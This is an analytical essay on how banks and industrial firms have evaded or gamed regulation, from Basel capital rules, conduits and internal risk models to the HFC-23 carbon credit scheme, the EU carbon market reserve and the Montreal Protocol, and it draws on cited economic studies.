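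Banks then began sponsoring money market funds themselves. *Explaining the Life Cycle of Bank-Sponsored Money Market Funds* (Jacewitz, Pogach and colleagues, 2024) examines funds for companies and other institutions between 1988 and 2016. Banks still could not pay interest on business customers' current accounts, so they set up funds to keep those customers within the same group. The banks with the most business deposits were the most likely to do this. After regulators tightened the rules on the funds following the 2008 financial crisis, growth stopped, and bank-sponsored funds were more likely than others to leave the industry.

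The regulators therefore took decades to respond fully, and some people think they still haven't. Macartney, McCracken and Watson (2026), in *If it looks like a duck, and quacks like a duck…*, describe a long-standing complaint that the funds sell bank-like services under the lighter rules for securities. But the delay did some good, because the funds paid savers interest that the cap had denied them. Closing the loophole in 1972 would have protected a rule that many economists considered a mistake.

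### Eight dollars of capital, or less than one

The rules on bank capital are easier to defend. A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its shareholders, who absorb losses before depositors do. Shareholders often want the bank to borrow more and use less capital, because they keep the profits in good years while others bear part of the cost of a collapse.

In 1988 bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, meeting in Basel, agreed that internationally active banks should have capital of at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets. Under this agreement, Basel I, each broad category of asset had a fixed weight:

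required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount

A $100 loan to a company had a weight of 100 per cent, so it required $8 of capital. A $100 mortgage usually had a weight of 50 per cent and required $4. American banks still used a flat 50 per cent weight for most mortgages in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

A bank could reduce its capital requirement by moving the loan to a conduit, a separate company that it managed. The conduit paid for the loan by selling commercial paper, short-term debt that usually lasts 30 days or less. Investors would buy the paper only if somebody promised to repay them, so the bank gave a guarantee. The capital the bank needed then depended on the kind of guarantee it gave.

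| Where the $100 company loan is | Amount that counts | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| On the bank's books | $100 | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a credit guarantee | $100 | $8.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before 2004 | $0 | $0.00 |
| In a conduit with a liquidity guarantee, US rule of 2004 | $10 | $0.80 |

A credit guarantee paid investors whatever happened to the loans. A liquidity guarantee was supposed to cover only a temporary shortage of cash, and did not apply once the loans were in default. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks made liquidity guarantees almost as strong as credit guarantees. The banks defined default using a measure that changed slowly, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The commercial paper nearly always matured before the loans met that definition, so investors got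 their money back and the bank was left with the bad loans.

A bank with $8 of capital could support $100 of company loans on its own books or, under the 2004 rule, $1,000 of them in a conduit. Conduits had $1.3 trillion of commercial paper outstanding by July 2007. The main buyers were money market funds, which were themselves a way round a banking rule.

When investors stopped buying the paper in August 2007, the banks had to honour their guarantees. Only 2.5 per cent of the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the conduits' assets lost 5 to 15 per cent of their value. Citigroup's conduits had been slightly larger than its regulatory capital, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had been more than twice the size of its own.

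Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used conduits to lower their capital requirements or for other reasons, such as a shortage of good investments elsewhere. Among 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006, those with less equity for their size made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees. Their use of conduits with credit guarantees, which served nearly the same purpose but did not lower capital requirements, showed no such pattern. This is strong evidence that the banks wanted the lower capital requirements.

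### A reform that banks escaped in nine months

Regulators had a chance to stop this before the crisis. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts in vehicles similar to conduits. The body that sets American accounting standards began a review, and the growth of conduits stalled. In January 2003 it told banks to put conduits on their balance sheets, and in December, after banks had asked for guidance, it issued a clearer version of the rule.

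This threatened banks because assets held in conduits, if counted as the banks' own, could raise their risk-weighted capital requirement. Those assets would then also count in a separate American test based on the leverage ratio.

Banks avoided that second test by using an exemption for conduits whose expected loss another party had agreed to bear. Expected loss is the probability of default multiplied by the loss if default occurs, and it was small because past defaults had been rare. By one estimate, the notes needed to transfer it were worth about 0.1 per cent of a conduit's assets. A bank could therefore move $1 billion off its balance sheet by selling $1 million of notes, while keeping the risk of any loss larger than the notes covered. Bank of America's largest conduit sold notes of this kind in October 2003, nine months after the first directive and before the clearer version was issued.

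Bank regulators relaxed the other requirement, so banks did not have to get round it. In July 2004 four American agencies ruled that conduit assets would not count towards risk-weighted assets, even if they were on the balance sheet. Banks had to hold only a tenth of the normal capital against liquidity guarantees. Conduits then began to grow again.

The standard-setters issued their first directive little more than a year after Enron collapsed, which is fast for financial regulation. Acting six months sooner would have made little difference while the exemption was so cheap to use, because the banks could have sold their notes six months sooner too. Haldane and Madouros found that a simple leverage ratio was better than risk-weighted measures at predicting which banks would fail, but the episode weakens the case for such a ratio, because banks can get round it if they can choose which assets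 go into it.

Spain and Portugal required banks to hold the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on their books, and Acharya and colleagues found that banks in these countries did not sponsor any conduits. Regulators elsewhere spent years adjusting their rules, but these two countries didn't need to revise theirs faster than banks could respond, because moving assets into a conduit saved no capital. Two countries are a small sample, and the rule didn't make their banks safe in general, as many Spanish savings banks later got into trouble with ordinary property loans.

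### When banks measure their own risk

Under Basel I's broad categories, a loan to a very safe company required as much capital as a loan to a risky one, so banks had a reason to prefer the risky loan, which paid more interest. Basel II, which European regulators were introducing in 2007, let banks calculate their capital requirements with their own models. For each loan, the bank estimated the probability that the borrower would default, how much the borrower would owe at default, and how much the bank would lose.

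This is intrinsic adaptive regulation, since the requirement changes whenever the estimates do. But the bank supplies the estimates.

A small change in the probability of default that a bank reports can greatly change how much capital it must hold. Suppose a bank lends a company $100 for two and a half years and would lose 45 per cent of the loan in a default. Basel II's formula requires about $7.40 of capital if the bank reports a 1 per cent probability of default, and about $5.60, nearly a quarter less, if it reports 0.5 per cent.

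In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used records of individual German loans to check what banks reported. Banks adopted the model-based approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with loans under the older method. In an earlier version, they found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet had lower risk weights.

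The banks with the most to gain understated risk the most. An innocent forecasting error would not explain that pattern, though a model built in good faith could also have been too optimistic in 2007, because it would have been based on data from years with few defaults. The banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the models, so it seems that someone in the bank knew these loans were risky.

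Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to one company together and each estimates the same borrower's risk. The banks with less capital reported lower risk, even after allowing for lasting differences between banks, such as some always being more optimistic. The pattern was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a supervisor would find it hardest to object. Their earlier version (2014), *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found differences of up to 1 percentage point in banks' estimates of a portfolio's probability of default.

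Comparing banks' risk estimates can show that they differ in a way that suits the banks, but not which estimates are right. The German study tests their accuracy by comparing forecasts with actual defaults. Together, the two comparisons make a convincing case that many banks lowered their capital requirements by reporting less risk. They don't show how much of this was deliberate, though the reduction in required capital is the same either way.

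Higher requirements can make the misreporting worse. In 2011 the European Banking Authority demanded more capital from some European banks. *When losses turn into loans* (2019) uses Portuguese data to show that these banks lent less overall but more to struggling companies whose loan losses they had been underreporting. Without new loans, such a company might go bankrupt, and the bank would have to report a loss that reduced its capital.

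### A limit on the models, then no models

Basel III, the response to the financial crisis, let banks keep using their own models but limited how far the models could reduce their capital requirements. One limit, the leverage ratio, requires a bank to hold capital worth at least 3 per cent of its total exposure, which includes many commitments that are not on its balance sheet. Under the other, the output floor, a bank that uses models must also calculate its risk-weighted assets with the regulator's standard weights, and its own figure can't fall below 72.5 per cent of the standard one.

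Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets come to $1,000 under the standard weights and $500 under its own models. Without the floor, it would need capital of 8 per cent of $500, or $40. With the floor, set at 72.5 per cent of the standard figure, it needs 8 per cent of $725, or $58. A bank already at the floor gains nothing by understating risk further, but one whose models give $900 can still lower its requirement by reporting $800.

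Behn and colleagues doubted this would be enough. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, a summary of their work for the Cato Institute, they argue that Basel III added complexity to a system whose complexity had let banks exploit it, and that simpler, more transparent rules would do more for stability.

American regulators have moved in that direction for loans. Their March 2026 proposals would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk. These banks would instead use a single, more detailed set of standard weights, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements* (2026). They would still have to meet a leverage ratio, but an output floor would be redundant for their loans because they would no longer be using their own models.

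Giving up the models wouldn't mean more capital, because the proposals would lower the largest banks' capital requirements by up to 4.8 per cent. A 2023 plan would have raised them by about 20 per cent, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, but the banks persuaded Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider. If firms can delay a revision, they don't have to find a way round the existing rule faster than regulators can revise it.

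Reuters reported on 1 December 2026 that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, expected a final vote on the rules that month (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The international agreement behind the rules dates from 2017, so the United States will have taken about nine years to adopt it, whereas Bank of America found a way round the accounting rule in nine months.

The banks now hope Bowman can win Democratic support for the new rules, because a future board would then find them harder to reverse. The advocacy group Better Markets has sued Bowman, accusing her of secretly meeting the heads of large banks to manipulate the rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules are still pending (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*).

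### Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators can also revise a rule in the wrong direction. After the financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion, while letting the Federal Reserve keep stricter rules for some banks above $100 billion. In 2019 the Federal Reserve divided large banks into categories, with lighter rules for the smaller banks among them.

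Silicon Valley Bank, which mostly served technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term, government-backed bonds. These had low risk weights because the borrowers were very unlikely to default, but the bonds' market value fell when interest rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 per cent is worth about $76 per $100 of face value once new bonds pay 4.5 per cent.

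Banks the size of Silicon Valley Bank could leave losses on bonds out of their regulatory capital until they sold the bonds. Suppose a bank has $8 of capital for every $100 of assets, and $40 of those assets are ten-year bonds that fall in value by about $9.50. The loss is more than all its capital, yet the bank can still report $8. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and regulators closed the bank two days after it announced the sale.

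The Federal Reserve published its own review the following month. It blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that supervisors had failed to recognise how serious the problems were and had not made the bank act quickly enough on those they did find. It concluded that the changes of 2018 and 2019, together with a less assertive style of supervision, had made these failings worse, but it could not show that the old rules would have saved the bank.

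A later independent review put more weight on how the Federal Reserve was organised. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) summarises Bowman's account of the preliminary findings: the people responsible for supervision in Washington did not carry it out themselves, and a growing number of committees delayed decisions. Bowman is therefore reorganising supervision into five regions, each with one accountable leader.

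The 2026 proposals would also require banks with more than $100 billion in assets to count most unrealised gains and losses on securities in their capital, according to Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* (2026). The change would phase in over five years, so it would finish more than eight years after the failure that exposed the gap.

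The bank took a familiar risk openly, and the regulator had made itself less likely to stop it, so this was hardly a case of a bank outpacing its regulator. Revising the rules faster in 2018 would not have helped, because that year's revision contributed to the problem.

A formula for updating thresholds might have helped. Bowman plans to propose adjusting fixed-dollar thresholds for inflation and economic growth every five years. If Congress had adjusted its 2010 threshold of $50 billion this way, the threshold would have reached roughly $70 billion by 2018. That would have spared banks that had grown only with the economy, and Silicon Valley Bank would still have crossed the threshold years before it failed.

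### Does a clearer rule make gaming easier?

The Federal Reserve is about to try a different trade-off in its annual stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in an imagined severe recession and determines part of their capital requirement. Under changes it adopted in September 2026 by six votes to one, it will invite comments each year on the test's models and scenarios. It will also average the results over two years, according to Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. Opening the models to comment will let outsiders find errors in them, but it will also let banks work out which assets the models treat too leniently and buy more of them.

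Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) explores this problem with a computer simulation. Each run has 80 firms and 240 periods. Firms try out seven strategies, from doing much more than the law requires to openly breaking it. They repeat what works and copy successful competitors. The simulation measures harm to consumers, on an arbitrary scale, and the share of firms whose conduct is just inside the legal limit.

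| Type of rule | Harm | Share of firms just inside the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 0.175 | 37% |
| Precise and fixed | 0.202 | 41% |
| Precise, with ordinary updating | 0.194 | 41% |
| Precise, with a regulator that learns by trial and error | 0.183 | 38% |
| Precise, with updating, random audits and an outcome-based backstop | 0.177 | 38% |

Under ordinary updating, the regulator moves the limit or changes the number of audits when it sees more harm or more firms crowding near the limit. This reduced harm by only 4 per cent compared with a precise fixed rule and barely changed the crowding. Many firms settled near the new limit. The regulator that learned by trial and error did better, but it changed the rules far more, which real firms would find hard to plan around.

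The best of the precise designs reduced harm by 12 per cent without increasing the total number of audits. It made audits less predictable and let the regulator intervene when a firm seemed to be causing harm, even if the firm was within the limit. Most of the improvement came from this power to intervene. In a smaller set of runs, removing it raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomness in audits raised harm only to 0.179.

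The vague rule did slightly better than all of these without being updated. Xufeng He does not conclude that laws should be vague, and the simulation leaves out courts, lobbying and political delay. A vague rule would probably look worse if firms had to pay lawyers to interpret it or if officials could enforce it against their enemies.

These results come from a simulation built on assumptions and include no data on real firms. The researcher chose the cost and harm of each strategy, and assumed that conduct near the limit is cheaper for the firm and worse for consumers. In the model, the precise rule makes the limit clearer, but it also speeds up copying between firms and makes loopholes more harmful. When only the measurement became more precise, harm was 0.179, close to the result for the vague rule. The simulation can show that gaming of this kind follows from a few plausible assumptions,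 but a regulator can't use it to predict how much gaming will occur.

The backstop also works only if the regulator can see the harm in time. A bank regulator could compare a model's forecasts with later losses and penalise banks that were too optimistic. But models differ most over rare, extreme losses, which may not occur for decades. A bank with a very optimistic model also has very little capital, so it may have failed by the time the regulator tries to fine it.

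### What evidence would settle it

Banks have moved faster than regulators whenever a rule was expensive and they could see a cheap way round it. But faster revision may not solve the problem. Under Basel II, capital requirements changed as often as the risk estimates did, and banks still understated their risk because they supplied the estimates. In Spain and Portugal, a rule that treated the same risk in the same way worked without revision. On this evidence, a regulator who has to choose should first make sure that firms can't save much by relabelling a risk or reporting it themselves, and then work on revising rules faster.

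This evidence has a serious selection bias. Economists study conduits because conduits caused a disaster, but they rarely study rules that banks obeyed for decades, so the published cases probably make evasion look more common and faster than it is. A better study would choose many rules before knowing how they turned out, then record when firms first avoided each one, how much of the risk escaped the rule and how long regulators took to respond.

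A test would also need to separate the effect of how quickly rules are revised from the effect of how they are designed, which the historical cases rarely do. Ideally, it would compare several countries that have nearly identical rules but revise them at different intervals. If much less risk escaped the rules where revisions were more frequent, speed would matter in its own right. If risk escaped just as easily through a new gap after each revision, regulators would do better to change what they measure.

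The European Union still lets banks use their own models to set risk weights, subject to an output floor, while the United States is preparing to stop allowing this for loans. Researchers could soon check whether risk weights track actual defaults more closely in one system than in the other. They could also check whether American banks begin to buy assets that get lenient treatment in the published stress-test models. If they do, regulators will be able to measure how long banks take to exploit a precise rule, and to see from the yearly revisions whether the Federal Reserve can catch up.

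## What happens when firms can foresee the next revision? The record in climate and ozone policy

Banks mostly looked for ways round rules that were already in force. A firm that foresees a revision may act before the regulator does, by changing the figures the regulator will use or by selling more of a product while it still can. Climate policy offers several well-documented cases, because many of its rules set out years in advance how governments will calculate a limit or a payment. The treaty that protects the ozone layer was about as predictable and worked much better.

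### When the waste was worth more than the product

Manufacturers use the gas HCFC-22 in air conditioners and to make Teflon. Producing 100 tons of it also creates between 1.5 and 4 tons of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas, as an unwanted by-product. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, counted a ton of HFC-23 as equal to 11,700 tons of carbon dioxide. The main producers in rich countries voluntarily captured and destroyed their HFC-23, but those in developing countries released it.

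Under the treaty's Clean Development Mechanism, a project in a developing country earned one credit for each ton of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that it kept out of the air. It could sell the credits to companies and governments in rich countries that had emission limits to meet. In *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential*, Wara (2008) worked out what this meant for a plant that produced 3 kilograms of HFC-23 with every 100 kilograms of HCFC-22:

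credits per kilogram of HCFC-22 = 0.03 × 11,700 ÷ 1,000 = 0.351

At €10 a credit, a plant could earn €3.51 for destroying the waste from each kilogram of HCFC-22 it made. Destroying that waste cost about €0.09, and the HCFC-22 itself sold for about €1.60, so a plant could earn more than twice as much from destroying its waste as from selling its product. Nineteen plants, nearly the whole industry in the developing world, joined the crediting scheme.

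The mechanism's executive board knew that plants might make extra gas just to destroy it. It admitted only plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, and it used data from those years to limit their credits. A plant could not earn credits on more HCFC-22 than it had made in its highest-output year. The board calculated credits using the plant's lowest annual waste rate in the period, capped at 3 per cent. But regulators had announced the programme in 2003, as Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) point out in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*. Managers therefore had a year or more to raise the figures that would determine their limits.

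Wara found that output at the participating plants grew by 50 per cent in the baseline period, whereas analysts had forecast 33 per cent. He could not tell whether the plants had expanded to earn credits or to meet demand. He also thought it suspicious that the average waste rate in the baseline data was 2.99 per cent, just below the 3 per cent maximum. The waste rate is weaker evidence, because the board approved that maximum in 2005, after the baseline years had ended, and 3 per cent was already a standard industry estimate.

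### What the plants did when their credits ran out

Better evidence came from the plants' later monitoring reports. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for destroying it. Carbon Market Watch's request to change the rule, *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), covers 162 reporting periods. In two of them, a plant had already used up its credits for the year. Both plants, one in Mexico and one in China, then ran at much lower waste rates. The Chinese plant averaged 1.1 per cent over five months while producing a normal amount of HCFC-22, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Note on AM0001*.

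These are only two plants, but the other plants' behavior was consistent with theirs. Their waste rates had varied a lot before the scheme, and most then settled at or just above the maximum that earned credits. One Chinese plant made 15 to 20 tons of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its annual limit. It then slowed down or stopped, and started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year. The UN panel that reviewed the rule counted twelve plants that stopped production when they reached the limit.

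Munnings and colleagues argue that total emissions may not have risen, because the limits also made plants destroy some gas without receiving credits for it. A plant that produced more than its old level got no credits for the extra waste gas. They estimated what 12 of the plants would have emitted without the scheme and compared this with the credits the rules allowed those plants between 2006 and 2013. In their middle scenario, the plants got credits for 5,926 tons of HFC-23 that they would not have emitted without the scheme, and destroyed 5,941 tons without receiving credits. The other two scenarios gave a net increase in emissions of about 8,000 tons and a net reduction of 34,000 tons.

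I don't put much weight on the near-perfect balance. One expert suggested the middle scenario, which assumes that each plant's HFC-23 emissions would have risen from their 2002 level until 2008 and then stayed constant. If plants could run at close to 1 per cent, some would probably have reduced their waste anyway to save materials, so more of the credits would have paid for imaginary reductions.

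The scheme was a poor bargain even if the errors canceled out. Wara cites an estimate that destroying all the HFC-23 in the developing world would cost about $31 million a year. He expected rich countries to pay between €250 million and €750 million for it.

### Who could change the rule

The executive board suspended the crediting method in 2010, and its expert panel then proposed cutting the maximum waste rate to 1.4 or 1 per cent, according to CDM Watch (2011). Carbon Market Watch had asked for 0.2 per cent. Wara's prices show how much the choice of rate mattered.

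| Maximum waste rate | Value of credits per kg of HCFC-22, at €10 a credit |
|---|---|
| 3% | €3.51 |
| 1.4% | €1.64 |
| 1% | €1.17 |
| 0.2% | €0.23 |

At 1.4 per cent, the credits would still have been worth slightly more than the product. According to the UNFCCC's *Request to the Meth Panel*, the board also considered allowing 1.2 per cent if plants outside the scheme burned their waste too. The later version of the rule used 1 per cent, but existing projects could keep the old terms until they renewed, usually after seven years.

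Governments that bought the credits went further. New Zealand banned companies in its carbon market from using HFC-23 credits from December 2012, and the EU did the same after April 2013. China, where most of the plants were, had a reason to keep the scheme going because it taxed the credit revenue at 65 per cent. It could have ordered the plants to destroy the gas, but Wara notes that doing so would have made the plants ineligible for credits.

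Calel (2011), in a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, argues that better baselines would not have solved the problem. Suppose the board announces that it will give no credits to a plant that opens only to earn them. Once the plant is running, the board must either give credits for destroying its waste or let the plant release it. The board prefers to give the credits, and the owner knows this in advance. This is the same time inconsistency that leads an agency to extend a deadline it promised to enforce.

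The threat turned out to be more credible than Calel's model implies. The board kept new plants out, and the EU stopped accepting credits from old ones. But the dilemma he describes was real. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants would release the equivalent of 112 million tons of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme and stopped destroying the gas. Calel prefers a fund that pays directly for destruction, unless the board can make its threats credible. The fund would need to pay only about €0.09 per kilogram of HCFC-22, but governments would have to provide the money, whereas credits attract private investors.

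Similar projects in Russia earned credits under Joint Implementation, Kyoto's scheme for projects in industrial countries. In 2011 three of them removed safeguards from their project documents and increased their output of waste gas to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found the increases at plants producing HFC-23 and another potent gas, sulphur hexafluoride, as Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports. At two or more of the plants, output of the main product did not rise to match, according to Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015). Higher demand for that product therefore cannot explain the extra waste gas, which makes the Russian evidence stronger than the growth at the Chinese plants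 before 2005.

The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) estimated that Joint Implementation credits for about 600 million tons, across all project types, may not represent real reductions. Companies in the EU's carbon market used almost two-thirds of all Joint Implementation credits, which may have weakened the EU's target by about 400 million tons, according to SEI's *Joint implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*.

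### Selling the oil before the tax arrives

While the HFC-23 plants could gain by changing the data behind a rule, the owner of an oil field can respond to an expected rule simply by choosing when to sell. As a result, a climate policy that people expect to become stricter may increase emissions today, an effect the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called the green paradox.

Suppose an owner can sell a barrel of oil at a profit of $40 now or $50 in five years. At 4 per cent interest, $50 in five years is worth about $41 today, so she waits. The table shows how a tax of $10 a barrel changes her choice.

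| | Profit from selling now | Profit from selling in five years, in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | $40 | $41 |
| Tax starts in five years | $40 | $33 |
| Tax starts now | $30 | $33 |

The owner sells now if the tax starts later, but waits if it starts immediately at the same level. More generally, the paradox arises when owners expect the tax to rise at a faster rate than the interest they can earn on today's profits. A government that announces a strict tax for the distant future and does little in the meantime risks encouraging owners to sell sooner.

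Economists have found some signs of this, mostly in prices. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf studied the American Acid Rain Program, which Congress passed in 1990 and which began to limit sulphur emissions in 1995. Coal prices fell between those dates, as the theory predicts. Power plants may have used somewhat more coal, but the researchers found no increase in the use of high-sulphur coal, whose owners had the most to lose from waiting. They think market conditions and other regulations prevented such an increase.

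Derek Lemoine studied the collapse of an effort to pass a climate bill in the US Senate in April 2010. Coal futures prices rose, which suggests that the expected bill had been holding them down. He estimated that the expectation had added more than 12 million tons of carbon dioxide, or roughly 0.2 per cent of a year's American emissions.

Norman and Schlenker found a larger effect for oil. Oil prices fell on days when bettors in a prediction market thought a US climate bill was more likely to pass. They calculated that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2 to 4 per cent. But they inferred this from prices, and the bill never passed, so nobody could check the estimate against actual consumption. The evidence for the mechanism is stronger than the evidence that climate laws do more harm than good.

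### The EU's self-adjusting reserve

Companies in the EU's carbon market can save spare allowances, each a permit to emit one ton, for later years. By the early 2010s they had saved so many that the price was very low. The market stability reserve, which began operating in 2019, reduces this surplus by formula. Every year the European Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation, and the number that governments may auction changes automatically. Under the rules that the EU adopted in 2023:

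- If the surplus is above 1,096 million, the reserve takes in 24 per cent of it by holding back new allowances from auction.
- If it is between 833 and 1,096 million, the reserve takes in whatever exceeds 833 million.
- If it is below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million.
- The EU cancels any allowances in the reserve above 400 million.

At the end of 2024, the surplus was about 1,148 million allowances. The formula therefore held back roughly 275 million allowances from auctions between September 2025 and August 2026. The reserve was already full, so adding these caused about as many to be cancelled.

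Before cancellation, when a country closed a coal plant, polluters elsewhere could use the plant's allowances, so total emissions stayed the same. Cancellation was meant to fix this. Some of the spare allowances now enter the reserve and are cancelled, so closing a coal plant this year can reduce total emissions.

Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl showed in 2021 that the effect can reverse when the closure is announced long in advance. If a government says today that its coal plants will close in ten years, companies expect allowances to be cheaper then. They have less reason to save allowances, so today's price falls and companies emit more. The surplus shrinks, the reserve takes in fewer allowances, and the EU cancels fewer.

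Suppose companies respond to an announcement by emitting 100 million tons more this year, which shrinks the surplus by 100 million allowances. If the surplus remains above 1,096 million, the reserve takes in 24 million fewer allowances in the first year. The surplus is then 76 million smaller than it would have been, so the reserve takes in about 18 million fewer in the second year and 14 million fewer in the third. After three years, about 56 million allowances that the EU would have cancelled are still available, and polluters will eventually use them. The closed plants' allowances also go to other polluters, so total emissions rise by about 56 million tons.

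This can happen without any company manipulating the market, since each is too small to change the surplus noticeably and is only reacting to a lower price. The regulator's chosen trigger moves the wrong way when people expect a cleaner future. A reserve that responded to the price would do better, because it would hold back more allowances when the price fell.

The size of the effect depends on whether companies plan ten years ahead, and many probably do not. The effect also disappears when the surplus falls below 833 million allowances, because the reserve then takes in nothing. Since the 2018 reforms, EU law has also allowed a government to cancel allowances itself when it closes a power plant. This works if the government is willing to give up the auction revenue.

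The 2023 reform removed a different flaw. Previously, the reserve took in about 200 million allowances if the surplus was 834 million, but none if it was 832 million. The new middle band removes this jump, but within the band, each allowance that companies don't save reduces the intake by a whole allowance instead of a quarter of one. The EU still uses the surplus as the trigger, so the perverse effect could be stronger within the band, at least in the first year.

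### Expected revisions in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 started with modest cuts. Governments agreed to freeze their use of the main CFCs, the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, at 1986 levels and to halve it by 1998. Firms could see that stricter limits might follow, because the treaty required scientists and technical experts to report at least every four years.

The treaty also made its limits easy to tighten. Governments can bring forward the cuts for a chemical already on the list by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The change then binds every member after about six months, without ratification by national parliaments. Only new chemicals need an amendment that each country must ratify. In 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the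 date to 1996.

Producers could do little to profit from knowing this. The baseline year had ended before governments signed the treaty, so rich countries could not inflate their baselines. The freeze also made it hard to sell more CFCs before the next cut. The expected cuts instead gave chemical companies a reason to develop substitutes early, since whoever had one ready would win the market.

The treaty also banned trade in CFCs with countries outside it, which made staying out costly. Developing countries got ten more years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs of making the change. The carbon market, by contrast, paid factories for each ton of gas they could show they had avoided emitting.

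In 2007 the Montreal Protocol's members brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, the chemicals that had replaced CFCs. The new schedule for developing countries repeated a mistake from the HFC-23 scheme by basing limits on average production in 2009 and 2010, which were still in the future. Carbon Market Watch's data show that production for uses that release the gas fell between 2007 and 2008, so there was no immediate rush to increase output. But the data end before the baseline years, when producing more would have raised the later limits.

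The new schedule also left out HCFC-22 used as a raw material for plastics, and production for this use grew unusually fast in 2008. The request for a rule change suggests that HFC-23 credits may have contributed. A later revision, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, requires ratifying countries to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable from 2020. Atmospheric measurements showed that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record high in 2018, although China and India had reported large reductions.

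### The CFC that came back

In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, even though countries had reported almost no production since 2010. The researchers compared air samples from several parts of the world and concluded that someone was probably making the gas illegally.

Other scientists then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaigning group, found Chinese manufacturers who openly said they used CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. The treaty's fund had earlier paid China to close its CFC factories.

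China increased inspections and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the rise. The treaty's members could correct the problem within a couple of years of its discovery, but illegal production had gone on for about six years before that. Much of the gas remains in the foam and will leak out for decades. Nobody confidently identified the source of the rest of the increase, partly because large regions had no monitoring station close enough.

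The producers could falsify their records but not the concentrations measured in the air over South Korea. Carbon credit auditors, by contrast, could measure precisely how much HFC-23 a plant destroyed, but they could not determine from this how much it would have made without the payments.

### Pledges under the Paris Agreement

Countries in the 2015 Paris Agreement also revise their commitments on a schedule. Every five years, each country submits a new climate pledge that is supposed to go further than its last. A global review two years before the pledges are due shows how far the total falls short of the agreement's goals. But each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

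This gives a government reason to pledge less than it expects to achieve, so that it can easily promise more next time. It can also choose a baseline that makes its target easier to meet. In 2025 China pledged to cut its emissions to between 7 and 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, without saying what the peak was. A higher peak would allow China to emit more in 2035. This resembles the baseline of the HFC-23 plants, but there is no evidence that China has increased its emissions for this reason. China also has strong economic reasons to expand clean energy.

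Nearly all countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest pledges under the Paris Agreement. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if countries fully carried out their pledges, and by 2.8°C under existing policies. A year earlier its estimates were 2.6 to 2.8°C and 3.1°C, but about 0.1°C of the improvement came from changes in method. The programme expected the United States' withdrawal from the agreement, which took effect in January 2026, to cancel another 0.1°C of the improvement.

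Projected warming has fallen a good deal since 2015, so the five-year cycle of pledges has probably kept some pressure on governments. But cheaper solar panels and batteries would also have lowered projected warming, and researchers cannot observe what governments would have pledged without the deadlines.

### Fix the baseline before announcing the rule

Firms knew roughly what was coming under both the HFC-23 scheme and the Montreal Protocol, so predictability alone does not explain why the HFC-23 scheme went so much worse. The HFC-23 plants could influence the figures that determined their payments, and they earned more when those figures got worse. CFC producers in rich countries had a baseline set from past data, and they were already under one limit while they waited for the next. A regulator can copy both features without keeping its plans secret. It can use data from before anyone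 expected a rule, and if it plans a strict limit later, it can impose a modest one immediately.

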